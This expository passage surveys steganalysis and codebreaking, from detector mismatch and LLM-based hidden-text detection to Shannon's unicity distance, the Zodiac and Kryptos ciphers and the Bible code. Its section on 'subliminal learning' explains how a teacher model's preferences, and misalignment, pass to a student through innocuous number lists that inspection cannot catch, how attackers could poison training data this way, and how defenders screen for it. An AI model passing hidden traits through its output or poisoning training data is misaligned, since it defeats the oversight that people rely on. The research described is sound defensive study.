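To interpret a flag, an investigator needs to know the base rate of hidden messages, and usually doesn't. *StegoAppDB*, a 2019 paper about a picture database for forensic work, reports that there was no known published study of how many people use steganography. It also reports that ready-made detection packages, including Stegdetect, could not reliably detect newer hiding methods.

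### Detectors on unfamiliar material

Stegdetect raised no false alarms on 1,500 camera photographs but thousands on images from eBay. Provos and Honeyman found that drawings and pictures with plain backgrounds often triggered it, and that many web pictures were of very low quality. They had calibrated the detector on photographs from one good camera, and most of the eBay images were unlike those.

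Researchers call this problem cover-source mismatch, where the cover is the innocent item that might carry a message. Most later detectors are machine-learning systems trained on labelled examples of innocent and message-bearing pictures. A hidden message changes a picture very slightly, so the detector has to learn the fine statistical texture of innocent pictures, but a different camera also changes that texture. *Detection of Classifier Inconsistencies in Image Steganalysis* (2019) also lists different resolutions, compression, zooming and filters as causes, and *Leveraging Data Geometry to Mitigate CSM in Steganalysis* (2023) adds sensor quality and picture content.

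Researchers usually train and test detectors on a few carefully prepared databases, where pictures vary less than they do in practice. According to *Blind Data Adaptation to tackle Covariate Shift in Operational Steganalysis* (2024), detectors built this way fail on real-world pictures from unknown sources. An investigator therefore can't rely on a good laboratory score to predict a detector's error rates on pictures from a suspect's phone. A second kind of mismatch occurs when the sender used a hiding method or message length that was absent from the detector's training data.

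One remedy is to train on a much wider range of pictures. Another is to train several detectors on different sources and use the one whose source is closest to the picture. But *Deep Learning in steganography and steganalysis from 2015 to 2018* (2019) suggests that the ultimate solution may be for the system to recognize unfamiliar material and raise an alarm or withhold its decision. That amounts to a verdict of "undetermined", which seems right for a picture unlike any the detector was trained on.

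### Language models as detectors of hidden text

Text can hide messages too, and language models have made this easier by generating fluent text to carry them. Detection has not kept up. Yan and colleagues reviewed 148 hiding methods and 60 detection methods, and found only five detection methods that researchers could adapt to large language models. Four of these fine-tune a model, and the fifth puts a few examples in the prompt.

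Bai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Next-Generation Steganalysis*, fine-tuned two open models, Llama and Bloomz, each with about seven billion parameters, to detect hidden messages in text. The examples without hidden messages were sentences from tweets, film texts and news, and those with hidden messages were generated by GPT-2, an older language model. Half of the examples in each test set had no hidden message, so guessing would score 50%.

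Without fine-tuning, the two models scored between 43% and 56%, which is essentially chance. After fine-tuning, they scored between 75% and 91%, while the best earlier detector on each test scored between 67% and 82%. *Linguistic Steganalysis via LLMs* (2024) also uses fine-tuned models, which either generate the answer as text or supply internal features to a simple classifier.

Bai and colleagues' models were much more accurate on longer sentences. They were right less than 80% of the time on sentences under ten tokens, at least 90% of the time on those over 20, and always on those over 70. A short tweet gives a detector very little to work with. For example, a model flagged a real tweet that consisted of the word "Yay" as hiding a message.

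Bai and colleagues then trained a general detector on a mixture of film texts and tweets. Its false-alarm rate ranged from 3.3% on one set of film reviews to 22.5% on a set of commonsense sentences that it had not trained on. The rate was 21.7% on tweets, which it had trained on, so unfamiliar material does not explain all the false alarms. Even the lowest rate is much too high when hidden messages are rare. If one text in 10,000 contained a message, only about 0.3% of the texts flagged by a detector with a 3.3% false-alarm rate would contain one.

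The same detector scored 85% on text from Discop, a hiding system whose designers prove that it leaves the language model's output distribution unchanged. In their proof, they compare GPT-2 text that carries a message with GPT-2 text that doesn't. Bai and colleagues instead compared Discop's text with the natural sentences in their datasets, so their result doesn't violate Cachin's bound. If the innocent examples had also come from GPT-2, no detector should have beaten 50%. Their detector may just have learned to recognize GPT-2's writing, and such a detector would raise false alarms on a lot of ordinary AI-written text.

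The models in this experiment are small and old by current standards. A current model would probably do better against hiding methods that distort the text, but even a better model cannot help against methods that leave no distortion.

### Number lists that change a model

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported an effect that they call subliminal learning. Schneier (2025), in *Subliminal Learning in AIs*, quotes their abstract: a model trained on number sequences from another model that prefers owls comes to prefer owls itself. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe a typical experiment, here with cats:

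1. The researchers instruct a model, the teacher, to love cats and think about them all the time.
2. They ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
3. They throw out every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators, and keep 10,000 of the rest.
4. They fine-tune a second copy of the original model, the student, on these answers. The student never sees the instruction about cats.
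5. They ask the student for its favourite animal.

Students trained this way often name the teacher's preferred animal far more than before. Cloud and colleagues found that misalignment (harmful dispositions in a model) can pass through harmless-looking data in the same way.

The effect can be very large. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) repeated the experiment with politicians. A student trained on numbers from an ordinary teacher mentioned Trump in about 0.06% of its answers, while one trained on numbers from a teacher that favored Trump did so in about 78%. Both students were versions of Qwen, an open model from Alibaba. But the results varied. Students named some animals less often after training on numbers from teachers that favored those animals, and a model called Ministral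 showed almost no effect.

Inspecting the numbers does not reveal the preference. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) used a language model to screen the lists for any association with the trait. For cats, the model looked for numbers such as 9 (nine lives) and 18 (roughly the hours a cat sleeps each day). *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) describes the patterns as invisible to human inspection. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell a panda-loving teacher's lists from ordinary ones. Given one list of each kind, it would pick the panda-loving teacher's list about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

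They conclude that the two sets of lists cannot be meaningfully separated, which is true for their classifier but cannot be true of the data as a whole. If lists from the two teachers had exactly the same distribution, no procedure could tell them apart, by the reasoning behind Cachin's bound. Training a student is such a procedure, so students trained in the same way on either set would turn out the same on average. The students differ, so the distributions must differ too. Probably each list carries very little evidence, and the evidence adds up over 10,000 lists.

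In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found part of the difference. They counted how often each number came first in a biased teacher's lists, then made artificial lists by drawing numbers at random with those frequencies. The only pattern left was that some numbers were more common than others. Training on the artificial lists still produced 40% to 92% of the original effect in Pythia-160M, a small open model, but only 5% to 36% in the larger OLMo-1B. In OLMo-1B, the order of the numbers, or their relation to the prompt, must therefore matter more.

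Cloud and colleagues found that the student picked up the teacher's preference only when both shared the same base model. One commenter on Schneier's post called this "very convoluted steganography" with the base model as the key. The comparison is good, but later work suggests that the models don't have to match exactly. Tang and colleagues got some transfer between models with different starting weights, training data and even architectures, though it was usually much weaker. Nief and colleagues found that the effect disappeared when they adjusted all of a model's weights instead of training a small add-on, but Tang and colleagues still saw it in Pythia-160M under full training.

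An investigator with the base model can also look for a preference without knowing what it is. In *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned copies of one model on different datasets from the same teacher, with each dataset covering a different task. They then found the weight change that was most consistent across the copies. When they exaggerated this change, the model began to mention the teacher's favourite animal in answers about other things. The calculation always returns some change, even if the teacher has no hidden trait, so Egan and colleagues treat it as a screening step whose result a person still has to interpret.

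The lists in these experiments probably don't contain a message. The researchers gave the teacher a preference and asked it for numbers, and nobody encoded anything in the answers for a recipient to read. One could object that researchers who repeat the experiment do want the student to pick up the preference. A company that trained one model on another's output could pass on a preference without anyone intending it. But *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* points out that an attacker could also use the effect to poison training data. The attacker's lists would contain something much closer to a message, although the student doesn't read it in any ordinary sense.

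The accidental lists and the attacker's lists could be identical, so a test might show that the teacher had a preference but not whether anyone meant to pass it on. Classifying the accidental lists as noise would be correct, but training a related model on them could still change its behaviour.

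## When a ciphertext has only one possible reading

An investigator can detect a hidden message by telling inputs that contain one from inputs that don't, but can read it only if the ciphertext fits just one of the texts the sender might have written. Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Labs, worked out in the 1940s when a ciphertext meets this condition. In a memo that was secret at the time, Shannon (1945) asked whether a codebreaker with unlimited time could solve a given cipher, and how much ciphertext would be enough for a unique solution. He later published the theory as *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949).

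### The one-time pad

With a one-time pad, no amount of ciphertext is enough to leave only one possible reading. The sender moves each letter of the message along the alphabet by the number of places given by the matching letter of a random key (A means no places, B means one, and so on, with A following Z).

A codebreaker who intercepts the ciphertext can pick any text of the right length and work out, by subtraction, the one key that would have produced it. Since all keys were equally likely, a message M of n letters had the same chance of producing this particular ciphertext C, whatever M was:

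P(C | M) = 1 / 26^n

It follows that P(M | C) = P(M). Each possible message is exactly as probable after the interception as before, so the codebreaker learns only the length. This is no longer true if the sender uses the key twice, because subtracting one ciphertext from the other cancels the key and leaves the difference between the two messages.

No cipher can be this secure with fewer keys than possible messages, because decrypting a ciphertext with every key would miss some of the messages, and the codebreaker could rule those out. History of Information's *Claude Shannon Writes the Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* reports that Shannon proved every theoretically unbreakable cipher must meet the same requirements as the one-time pad.

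### How much text is enough

The Vigenère cipher uses the same arithmetic, but with a short key that the sender repeats along the message. Suppose someone intercepts WNAIW and knows that the key has five letters. The key FFFEF turns the ciphertext into RIVER, and the key ANHEF turns it into WATER. The roughly 11.9 million five-letter keys produce every string of five letters, including every five-letter English word, so the ciphertext gives the interceptor no reason to favour one word over another.

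More text helps because the same key has to decrypt each group of five letters. If the full ciphertext is WNAIWLRCIQ, the key ANHEF gives WATERLEVEL, while FFFEF gives RIVERGMXEL. A wrong key that happens to produce a word from the first five letters will usually fail on the next five.

The number of letters needed to rule out the wrong keys depends on the redundancy of the language. If every string of letters were equally likely to be a message, each letter would carry log₂ 26, or about 4.7, bits of information. English letters carry only about 1.5 bits on average, because earlier letters make later ones partly predictable. The redundancy D is the difference, 3.2 bits per letter. Only a fraction of about 2^(−3.2n) of all n-letter strings therefore reads as English.

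Now suppose that a wrong key turns the ciphertext into what might as well be a random string. Let H(K) be the key entropy, which is the base-2 logarithm of the number of keys when all are equally likely. The expected number of spurious solutions, meaning wrong keys that still yield sensible text, is then about

2^(H(K) − nD)

This falls to one when n reaches

U = H(K) / D

which is the unicity distance. For a five-letter Vigenère key it is 23.5 / 3.2, or about seven letters. WNAIW is shorter than that and the ten-letter version is longer.

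In a simple substitution cipher, the key is a scrambled alphabet that gives each letter a fixed replacement. There are 26! such alphabets, or about 4 × 10^26, so the key entropy is 88.4 bits and the unicity distance is 88.4 / 3.2, roughly 28 letters. The number of spurious solutions falls very steeply on the way there:

| Length of ciphertext | Expected spurious solutions |
|---|---|
| 10 letters | 10^17 |
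| 20 letters | 22 million |
| 25 letters | 340 |
| 28 letters | 0.4 |
| 30 letters | 0.005 |
| 40 letters | 10^−12 |

Each extra letter divides the number by about nine.

We can tell from these figures when fluent output is evidence of a correct reading. A program that tries millions of keys and keeps the most readable output will find something readable in almost any short ciphertext. A language model that goes straight to a fluent answer has also selected for readability, without even showing a key. But if one simple-substitution key turns all 40 letters of a ciphertext into good English, that is very unlikely to be an accident.

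The one-time pad fits the same formula. Its key grows by 4.7 bits with every letter, while the redundancy grows by only 3.2, so no length of ciphertext is enough to determine the message. The key of a running-key cipher is ordinary prose, so it grows by only about 1.5 bits per letter. In principle the ciphertext soon determines both the message and the key, which is why Brown could make progress on Tomokiyo's running-key challenge.

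### What the formula takes for granted

Part of Shannon's result holds without the assumption that wrong keys produce random strings. Shannon called the uncertainty that remains about the key after an interception its equivocation. It is a conditional entropy, like the one Rao and colleagues measured for the Indus signs. If the sender picks the key independently of the message, and anyone with the key and the ciphertext can read the message, then

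H(K | C) = H(K) + H(M) − H(C) ≥ H(K) − nD

The inequality holds because n letters of ciphertext have at most 4.7n bits of entropy, and n letters of English have at least 1.5n. Below the unicity distance the right side is positive, so on average some doubt about the key must remain, however skilled the codebreaker is. Above that distance this is no longer guaranteed, but the claim that only one key survives does depend on wrong keys behaving like random ones.

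In simple substitution, many keys differ only in letters that the ciphertext doesn't contain, and these all give the same reading. There are therefore far more keys than different texts, and a codebreaker may be sure of the message while part of the key is still unknown. In 2026, Fangyuan Lin tested a related question with passages from six novels. More than 99% of the distinct 18-letter passages could be identified under a simple substitution, although the classical estimate of the length needed for a unique reading is 28 letters. The statistician Andrew Gelman pointed out that the candidates all came from a fixed collection of books. Choosing among those passages is much easier than choosing among everything anyone could write.

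The figure of 1.5 bits per letter is also an average over long passages of ordinary English. It would imply only about 180 readable five-letter strings (2^7.5), but a dictionary lists thousands of five-letter words. So the formula undercounts spurious solutions for very short texts, where people most need it. It also undercounts them when the sender leaves out vowels or small words, because that removes redundancy.

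The unicity distance calculation also assumes that the codebreaker knows the type of cipher. Not knowing the type has the same effect as a longer key. If a thousand types are equally likely, this adds ten bits to the key, which raises the unicity distance by only about three letters. But if a solver invents extra steps along the way, such as skipping a symbol or reversing a line, nobody has listed the possible methods, so there is no way to work out how much text would be enough.

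Context works in the solver's favour. A codebreaker who knows that a message comes from a weather station can discard most of English, and the discarded part counts as extra redundancy. A correctly guessed word gives away part of the key directly. In a simple substitution, a known word with five different letters fixes about 23 of the 88 bits. (If the guess is wrong, of course, the solver has just narrowed the search to spurious solutions.)

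A ciphertext can have a single solution that no one can find. For a modern cipher with a 128-bit key, the formula gives only 40 letters, about one short sentence, but no codebreaker could search through all the keys.

### Two very short Playfair puzzles

The best practical test of these ideas is a series of puzzles by Klaus Schmeh, a German author on cryptology. They use the Playfair cipher, in which the sender writes a scrambled alphabet into a five-by-five grid (I and J share a square) and replaces the letters two at a time according to their positions. Solvers broke a 50-letter message on the day Schmeh posted it, and later broke messages of 40, 30, 28 and 26 letters. The next two puzzles, with 24 and 22 letters, went unsolved for years.

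Cipher Deavours had estimated in 1977 that the Playfair unicity distance was 22.69 letters, which falls between the two. With 3.2 bits of redundancy the formula gives about 25, so both puzzles might be too short. (Some grids are equivalent, which leaves 24! different keys, or 79 bits.)

*New records for Playfair solutions* describes more than a year of attempts by Bean and Helm. Their programs changed the key step by step and kept changes that made the output's letter sequences more typical of English. This produced many readable phrases. Early top candidates for the 22-letter puzzle included "lured by some of their food" and "firm developed the brief". The second was wrong, even though it was natural enough English to appear on an architecture website.

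Bean and Helm then turned to bigger models. The largest was a 2014 language model built from about 23 terabytes of web text. It was a table of how often sequences of up to five words occur, with 500 billion entries, rather than a neural network like today's chatbots. They used it to score about 1.8 billion candidates for the 22-letter puzzle and 4 billion for the 24-letter one. The highest-scoring candidate for the shorter puzzle was "would everyone care for it".

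Schmeh then told them that the intended solution was among the model's top 5,000 candidates for the 22-letter puzzle and its top 2,000 for the 24-letter puzzle, and that both messages might be relevant to a spy. After a long search by hand, they settled on MONEY IS HIDDEN BEHIND HUT and FIND DEAD DROPS BELOW BRIDGE.

The model cut 1.8 billion candidates to 5,000, but a codebreaker without Schmeh's hints would still have had no good reason to choose the one about the hut. Bean and Helm conclude that nobody could in practice identify the intended solution. They blame the missing small words. "The money is hidden behind the hut" would have scored very well, but Schmeh had dropped both articles to save space. By contrast, the 26-letter message, WAIT FOR FURTHER INSTRUCTIONS, came first in both of their word-based models.

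A current language model would probably rank the true solutions higher, particularly if told to expect a spy's instructions. But a model can only estimate what people are likely to write. If a hundred messages fit the ciphertext and are about equally likely, the best possible model gives each about a 1% probability.

### Thirteen symbols from the Zodiac killer

In April 1970, the San Francisco Chronicle received a cipher from the Zodiac killer that follows the words "My name is" and has 13 symbols, eight of them different. Foxon writes in *On the 32-Character Zodiac Cipher* that nobody has proposed a convincing solution, and that the keys to the killer's two solved ciphers produce nonsense when applied to it. The second solved cipher has 340 symbols, far more than its unicity distance, which von zur Gathen puts between 80 and 152 in *Unicity Distance of the Zodiac-340 Cipher*. The 13-symbol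 cipher is less than half as long as the unicity distance even for simple substitution.

People still often claim to have solved the cipher. In late 2025, news outlets reported that Alex Baber, an amateur investigator, had used AI to generate millions of names and narrow them down to one. The Los Angeles Times, quoted by Gruber (2025), reported that the name was an alias of a man police had once listed as a suspect in the 1947 murder of Elizabeth Short, known as the Black Dahlia. Police cleared him in their first investigation, according to FindTube's *Zodiac and Black Dahlia SOLVED! By Sherlock or Charlatan?*, a transcript of a video examining the claim. Baber said he had shared the solution with the FBI, according to the radio station WFMD. The evidence from the cipher does not support an accusation against this man or anyone else.

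The name Baber proposes has the right number of repeated letters, but Hodel (2026) points out in *Z13 Reality Check* that they don't fall where the cipher's symbols repeat. Hodel promotes a rival suspect, but anyone can check this point. Baber therefore adds a step before the solver replaces symbols with letters. The symbols go into a grid of two rows and seven columns, with one blank, and the solver can put the columns in any of 5,040 orders.

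In the 13-symbol cipher, three symbols occur twice and one occurs three times. Two letters of English match about once in 15 tries, and three match about once in 190, so a wrong 13-letter name has its repeats in the right places roughly once in 650,000. (This allows several symbols to stand for one letter, as they do in the killer's solved ciphers.) If the police had a list of 1,000 innocent suspects with 13-letter names, the chance that any of them fitted under plain substitution would be only about one in 650. If the solver may also reorder the columns, about eight of them should fit.

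The video's presenter found close to 80,000 names using only Baber's steps. These steps also produce phrases that would naturally follow "My name is", such as "known by nobody" and "written within". The presenter found many names and phrases that fit even with plain substitution and no rearranging.

Three former employees of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US codebreaking agency, still endorsed Baber's solution. Their main argument is that the column order, 3-4-5-7-2-1-6, comes from a keyword. Dropping the first E and the Z from ELIZABETH leaves LIABETH. Numbering these letters from 1 to 7 and then sorting them alphabetically puts the numbers in this order. They regard this as strong confirmation because Elizabeth was the Black Dahlia's first name.

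The match is less surprising than it looks. There are 36 ways to drop two letters from a nine-letter word, so up to about one such word in 140 will give a given column order. "One girl" and "on a desk" both give this one without dropping a letter, and so does "Robinson" minus an O. The analysts also looked for a keyword after they had the name, and a victim, a place or a phrase from the killer's letters might have seemed just as meaningful to them. The match would be impressive if they had named Elizabeth in advance as the only keyword they would accept.

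Ed Giorgio, one of the three, replied that a short cipher can sometimes be broken when real-world facts narrow the possibilities. This is right in principle, and is the same point made about context above. But the solver has to settle on the facts before seeing which name they favour. In their report, the three analysts test the name using assumptions that they say "it suggests we should have used all along". One of their filters rejects a surname if less than 10% of the people who bear it are identified as white, because survivors described a white man. None of this helps if the killer used a nickname or somebody else's name, or lied. The killer had written "In this cipher is my identity" with the first cipher, but the solution contained no name.

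Other specialists were unpersuaded. Schmeh called the solution indistinguishable from coincidence. Schneier told the presenter that he had raised the same objections with Baber. Tomokiyo agreed that the analysts had found a chain of incredibly strong coincidences, but still considered their solution one of many possible ones. Tomokiyo suggested using Baber's method to look for Giorgio's own name.

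People keep proposing solutions that contradict one another. *A Vigenère Solution to the Zodiac Killer's Z13 Cipher* (2026), a self-published preprint that lists the AI company Anthropic as a contributor, uses a different method and arrives at a different name. It treats "My name is" as the first eight letters of the hidden text, which leaves five letters for the name, the same number as in WNAIW. In October 2026, Králl (2026) still ran under the Hungarian headline *Az AI megfejtette, ki volt a Zodiákus gyilkos* ("AI has worked out who the Zodiac killer was"), though the article itself qualifies the claim with "allegedly".

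George Lasry, who led the team that deciphered more than 50 letters by Mary, Queen of Scots, sees no value in any decryption of a text this short and thinks the killer died without revealing the secret. His view implies that the message is unrecoverable for anyone who has only the 13 symbols and the letter around them. The symbols may also be just decoration, although the killer's first two ciphers contained real messages. If somebody found the killer's worksheet, as Ryabov found the deciphered letter from Danzay, the message might become readable.

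## How codebreakers test a claimed solution

In 1957 the American codebreakers William and Elizebeth Friedman published *The Shakespearean Ciphers Examined*, a study of claims that ciphers in Shakespeare's works name someone else, usually Francis Bacon, as the author. The Friedmans accepted that such a cipher was possible. Bacon had invented a suitable one, which represents each letter of the message by a pattern of two slightly different typefaces across five letters of ordinary text.

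Elizabeth Wells Gallup claimed to have found this cipher in early printed books. The Friedmans, who had worked with Gallup when they were young, reported that other people couldn't sort the letters into two typefaces the way she did. Old type wears down and ink spreads, so many letters could belong to either typeface. If a solver is unsure about two letters in every group of five, each group has up to four possible readings, and twenty groups together have up to about a trillion. The Friedmans used another claimant's method to extract a message naming Theodore Roosevelt as the true author of the play.

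They asked two things of a solution. The text had to make sense, and the method had to lead to that text and no other, so that independent investigators would agree. Láng, in *A Typology of Pseudo-Cryptology*, a 2025 survey, adds that anyone should be able to try the key on a different portion of the ciphertext. Together these demands come to roughly four tests:

1. Other people can apply the key and get the same text.
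2. The rule stays the same throughout, and any exception has a better justification than that it improves the text.
3. The key also produces sense in parts of the ciphertext that the solver didn't use to find it.
4. The solver made few free choices.

Shannon's arithmetic applies to the fourth test. A free choice between two options adds one bit to the key, and each additional letter of sensible English has 3.2 bits of redundancy, enough to offset about three such choices.

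### What an analyst can measure beforehand

Codebreakers can reject some claimed solutions without reading the plaintext, because simple counts on the ciphertext limit what kind of cipher it can be. In English, E makes up more than 12% of letters and Z less than 0.1%. A transposition cipher only rearranges the letters, so it doesn't change these frequencies. Scientific American's *How the World’s Most Famous Code Was Cracked* describes how cryptographers used this on K3, the third of the four messages on the Kryptos sculpture. Its letter counts matched ordinary English, so they correctly suspected a transposition.

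A simple substitution gives the frequent letters new names but leaves the counts just as uneven. William Friedman's index of coincidence measures this unevenness without regard to which letter is which. It is the chance that two letters picked at random from the text are the same:

IC = Σ nᵢ(nᵢ − 1) / [N(N − 1)]

Here N is the length of the text and nᵢ is the number of times the i-th letter of the alphabet occurs. The index is about 1 in 15 for English and 1 in 26 for random letters. Vigenère ciphertext usually has an index well below that of English, because the cipher turns each plaintext letter into several ciphertext letters.

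To find the length of a Vigenère key, an analyst can use the Kasiski examination, published in 1863. If the word THE is encrypted with the same part of the key twice, the same three ciphertext letters appear twice, and the distance between them is a multiple of the key length. Repeats that are 30, 45 and 70 letters apart suggest a key of five letters. Some repeats are coincidences, so the analyst needs more than one. The analyst then sorts the ciphertext into five groups, one for each key letter. Each group is a Caesar cipher, with the letter frequencies of English shifted along the alphabet.

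All this needs enough text. The first Kryptos message, K1, has 63 letters and the key PALIMPSEST, so each of the ten piles holds only six or seven letters. K2 has 372 characters and the eight-letter key ABSCISSA, so each pile holds about 46.

The fourth message, K4, has 97 letters, and two of them picked at random match about once in 28 tries. By this measure K4 looks like random letters, so it is almost certainly neither a simple substitution nor rearranged English. However, its sculptor, Jim Sanborn, has confirmed that it contains a message.

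### Which ciphers allow a firm check

Láng's typology orders ciphers by how far anyone can confirm a solution. Simple substitution and Vigenère ciphers are among the easiest to confirm. Early modern scribes spelled inconsistently, made mistakes, and varied in whether they treated u and v as the same letter, which causes practical difficulties. But once someone has a key, others can apply it to the rest of the text, so disputes seldom last.

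Solutions to homophonic ciphers, in which several symbols can stand for one letter, are harder to test. Historical ones often add symbols for syllables and whole words, and symbols that mean nothing. A symbol for a whole word may occur only once or twice, so a codebreaker has to guess it from context, which may consist of other guesses. Láng considers Shannon's formula an entirely objective check on the letter part of such ciphers. That seems slightly overstated, because someone still has to decide how much freedom the solver had.

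In a book cipher, numbers refer to words or letters in a book that the sender and recipient have agreed on. The best-known examples are the three Beale ciphers, which supposedly lead to treasure in Virginia. James B. Ward is said to have deciphered the second by numbering the words of the Declaration of Independence and taking their first letters. Nobody has found a book that works for the other two.

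When cryptologists repeated Ward's procedure, they got a much messier text than the published one. Copies of the Declaration differ slightly, and the encoder also miscounted many words. Yet Ward apparently used the same version in the 1880s that Beale had used in the 1820s, and made the same counting errors, without mentioning any difficulty. One explanation is that Ward wrote the cipher himself. In that case, the second cipher would still contain a message, but the other two might be noise.

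Other details are also suspicious. The third cipher supposedly lists thirty treasure hunters and their relatives in 618 characters, which leaves about ten letters for each of sixty names and nothing for addresses. Applying the Declaration to the first cipher produces nonsense except for a stretch that runs through the alphabet from A to P, which can hardly be an accident. Some people attribute this stretch to a bored hoaxer, while others see it as a hint of a second layer of encryption. Recent statistical studies mostly favour a hoax, but according to Láng, codebreakers agree that nobody can prove that a sequence of numbers is an undecodable hoax.

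Artificial languages come last, because their symbols stand for words or ideas. Láng imagines a solver who declares that a text is a list of nouns with no grammar. The solver could turn any text into a list of demons or alchemical terms, and nobody could refute the solution.

The Rohonc Codex, an illustrated manuscript in an unknown script, belongs to this class. Gábor Tokai and Levente Király argue that it is a religious work written in a code that represents words. Their rule is that each symbol has one meaning and every exception must be justified, but in their dictionary "we", "man" and "you" share a symbol group, which leaves them a lot of freedom. In their favour, the vocabulary from one part of the codex makes other parts readable, and the numbers match the Gospels: five loaves and two fish, twelve baskets, ten thousand talents. Láng finds this convincing, but readers have to learn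 most of the proposed language before they can judge the solution.

### Two solutions of the Zodiac killer's second cipher

The Zodiac killer's 340-symbol cipher, from 1969, has had both a rejected solution and an accepted one. Amateurs had solved the killer's first cipher, which was homophonic, by guessing that it contained the word "kill", and many people suspected the second was homophonic too.

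A noted historian of cryptography proposed a solution to the first half. Other specialists rejected it because it hardly ever encoded a letter the same way twice. Láng describes a problem with about 170 characters and nearly 100 cipher symbols. A key that assigns a letter to each of 100 symbols takes up to 470 bits, while 170 letters of English supply about 544 bits of redundancy. That leaves 74 bits for any other choices the solver makes. Correcting one letter takes about 12 bits to specify which of the 170 letters to change and which of the 25 others to change it to, so about six corrections would use up those 74 bits.

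In December 2020, David Oranchak, Sam Blake and Jarl Van Eycke solved the whole message. They suspected that the killer had also rearranged the symbols, so Blake generated about 650,000 possible reading orders, and Van Eycke's program searched for a substitution key for each one. One order, which moves one row down and two columns across at each step, produced phrases such as "trying to catch me" and "the gas chamber". They used these phrases to work out the first nine rows, then applied the same key to the rest.

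Trying 650,000 orders adds only about 19 bits of freedom, which the redundancy in six letters of English is enough to offset. The key for the cipher's 63 different symbols adds at most another 296 bits, while the 340 letters provide nearly 1,100 bits of redundancy. The killer seems to have slipped while writing the second part and arranged the last two rows differently, so the solvers had to make extra assumptions there, but the margin is large enough to cover them.

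In the plaintext, the writer also denies being the man on "the TV show". Shortly before the killer posted the cipher, a man claiming to be the Zodiac had phoned a television programme and talked about the gas chamber. The solvers had not used this fact to find the key. By the following night many others had tested the solution, and the FBI confirmed it.

### The Bible code and its control

In 1994 Doron Witztum, Eliyahu Rips and Yoav Rosenberg reported in the journal *Statistical Science* that the Hebrew text of Genesis seemed to contain information about rabbis who lived long after it was written. They searched for words whose letters are evenly spaced in the text. Láng gives the example of GENERALIZATION, in which every third letter spells NAZI.

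Such words are extremely common in a long text. Genesis has 78,064 letters, which allows about a billion combinations of a starting point and a spacing for a four-letter word. If the 22 Hebrew letters were equally frequent, any given four-letter word would turn up about 4,300 times. Finding a rabbi's name therefore means nothing, and Witztum and colleagues designed a more careful test:

1. They listed 32 famous rabbis, with various forms of each name and the dates of birth or death.
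2. They measured how close together the names and the matching dates appeared in Genesis.
3. They shuffled the dates among the rabbis 999,999 times and measured again each time.

They calculated that chance would produce a result as good as the correct pairing's only about 16 times in a million. Their control input, a text known to hold no message of this kind, was the opening of a Hebrew translation of *War and Peace*, cut to the length of Genesis. The effect did not appear there.

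Brendan McKay, Dror Bar-Natan, Maya Bar-Hillel and Gil Kalai replied in the same journal in 1999, objecting mainly to step 1. A medieval rabbi may have a personal name, a family name, several titles and an acronym, with more than one spelling for each, so whoever draws up the list has many choices. McKay and colleagues made different choices, which they considered about as defensible, and their list did comparably well in *War and Peace*.

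It takes surprisingly few choices to get such a result. Sixteen yes-or-no decisions about which names to include give 65,536 possible lists. If those lists behaved like independent tries, the best of them would typically reach a score that chance produces about once in 65,000 attempts, which is close to the published figure. (They are not really independent, so a few more decisions would be necessary.)

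Witztum and colleagues answered that an independent expert had compiled the names in advance. McKay and colleagues could not show directly that anyone had tuned the list to Genesis. But they also ran new experiments with fresh data, and none detected the effect, which is harder to explain away. The original control was weaker than it looked because it used a list that might already have been fitted to Genesis. A fair comparison would give someone the same freedom to choose names for *War and Peace*.

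The journalist Michael Drosnin turned the idea into popular books and claimed to have predicted the assassination of Yitzhak Rabin. He said he would take his critics seriously if they found assassinations in *Moby Dick*. McKay and colleagues soon found those of Indira Gandhi, Abraham Lincoln and Leon Trotsky, with "hammer" near Trotsky's name. They also found Princess Diana's name crossing those of Dodi al-Fayed and their chauffeur. This was harder than Drosnin's task because written English includes vowels, which makes names longer than in Hebrew.

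Drosnin's method fails the third and fourth tests. It ignores nearly all of the text, and it lets the solver choose the names, the spacing and which nearby words count as relevant. McKay's results show that the method would report a hidden message in Genesis whether or not there was one, but they don't prove that there isn't one.

### Kryptos K4

In September 2025 two journalists, Jarett Kobek and Richard Byrne, learned the plaintext of K4 without breaking the cipher. After an auction listing mentioned that Sanborn's coding charts were in the Smithsonian Institution's archives, Byrne photographed the papers, and Kobek noticed taped-together scraps with the plaintext on them. According to Scientific American's *A Solution to the CIA’s Kryptos Code Is Found after 35 Years*, Sanborn confirmed that the text was authentic and said he had included the scraps by mistake. The Smithsonian sealed the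 files for 50 years at his request.

Kobek and Byrne know the right answer but not the method, so they have no solution in the codebreaker's sense. Elonka Dunin, who helps run a large group of Kryptos enthusiasts, distinguished having the words from having the method. She said people who claim a solution but can't show the method "just get booed out of the room".

The rule is needed because, as with a one-time pad, every 97-letter text has a 97-letter key that will produce it from the ciphertext, so finding such a key is no evidence that the text is correct. A key made from a repeated word would be strong evidence. We know the journalists' text is right because it came from the sculptor's own papers, and nobody could have confirmed it from the ciphertext alone.

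Sanborn had already published some of the plaintext as clues, including EAST NORTHEAST and BERLIN CLOCK. These 24 letters would have been an excellent test of any solution found without them. A solver who assumes them from the start can test a solution only on the other 73 letters.

The archive Sanborn auctioned in November 2025 sold for close to $1 million, as WBUR's *Info to decipher secret message in sculpture at CIA headquarters* (2025) reports. The buyer was Paradigm, a California investment firm. Paradigm (2026) announced in June that it had arranged to check answers without seeing the plaintext. Sanborn typed the solution into a new computer, a program turned it into a fingerprint with a one-way function, and the company wiped the machine. A website now computes each submission's fingerprint the same way and compares it with the solution's. Each try costs a dollar, to discourage bulk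 guessing.

This system tests only the words, so it would accept the text from the archive even if the solver had no method, and it might reject a genuine solution that differed by a single letter. But a solver's arguments can't change the result, which is useful when so many people are convinced they have succeeded. Paradigm reported in June 2026 that AI-assisted attempts had surged and that none had worked. K4 was still unsolved then, and Kobek had again promised never to publish the plaintext, according to Il Post's *Ora è una società di criptovalute a custodire la soluzione* (2026).

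### The Cyphral Distich

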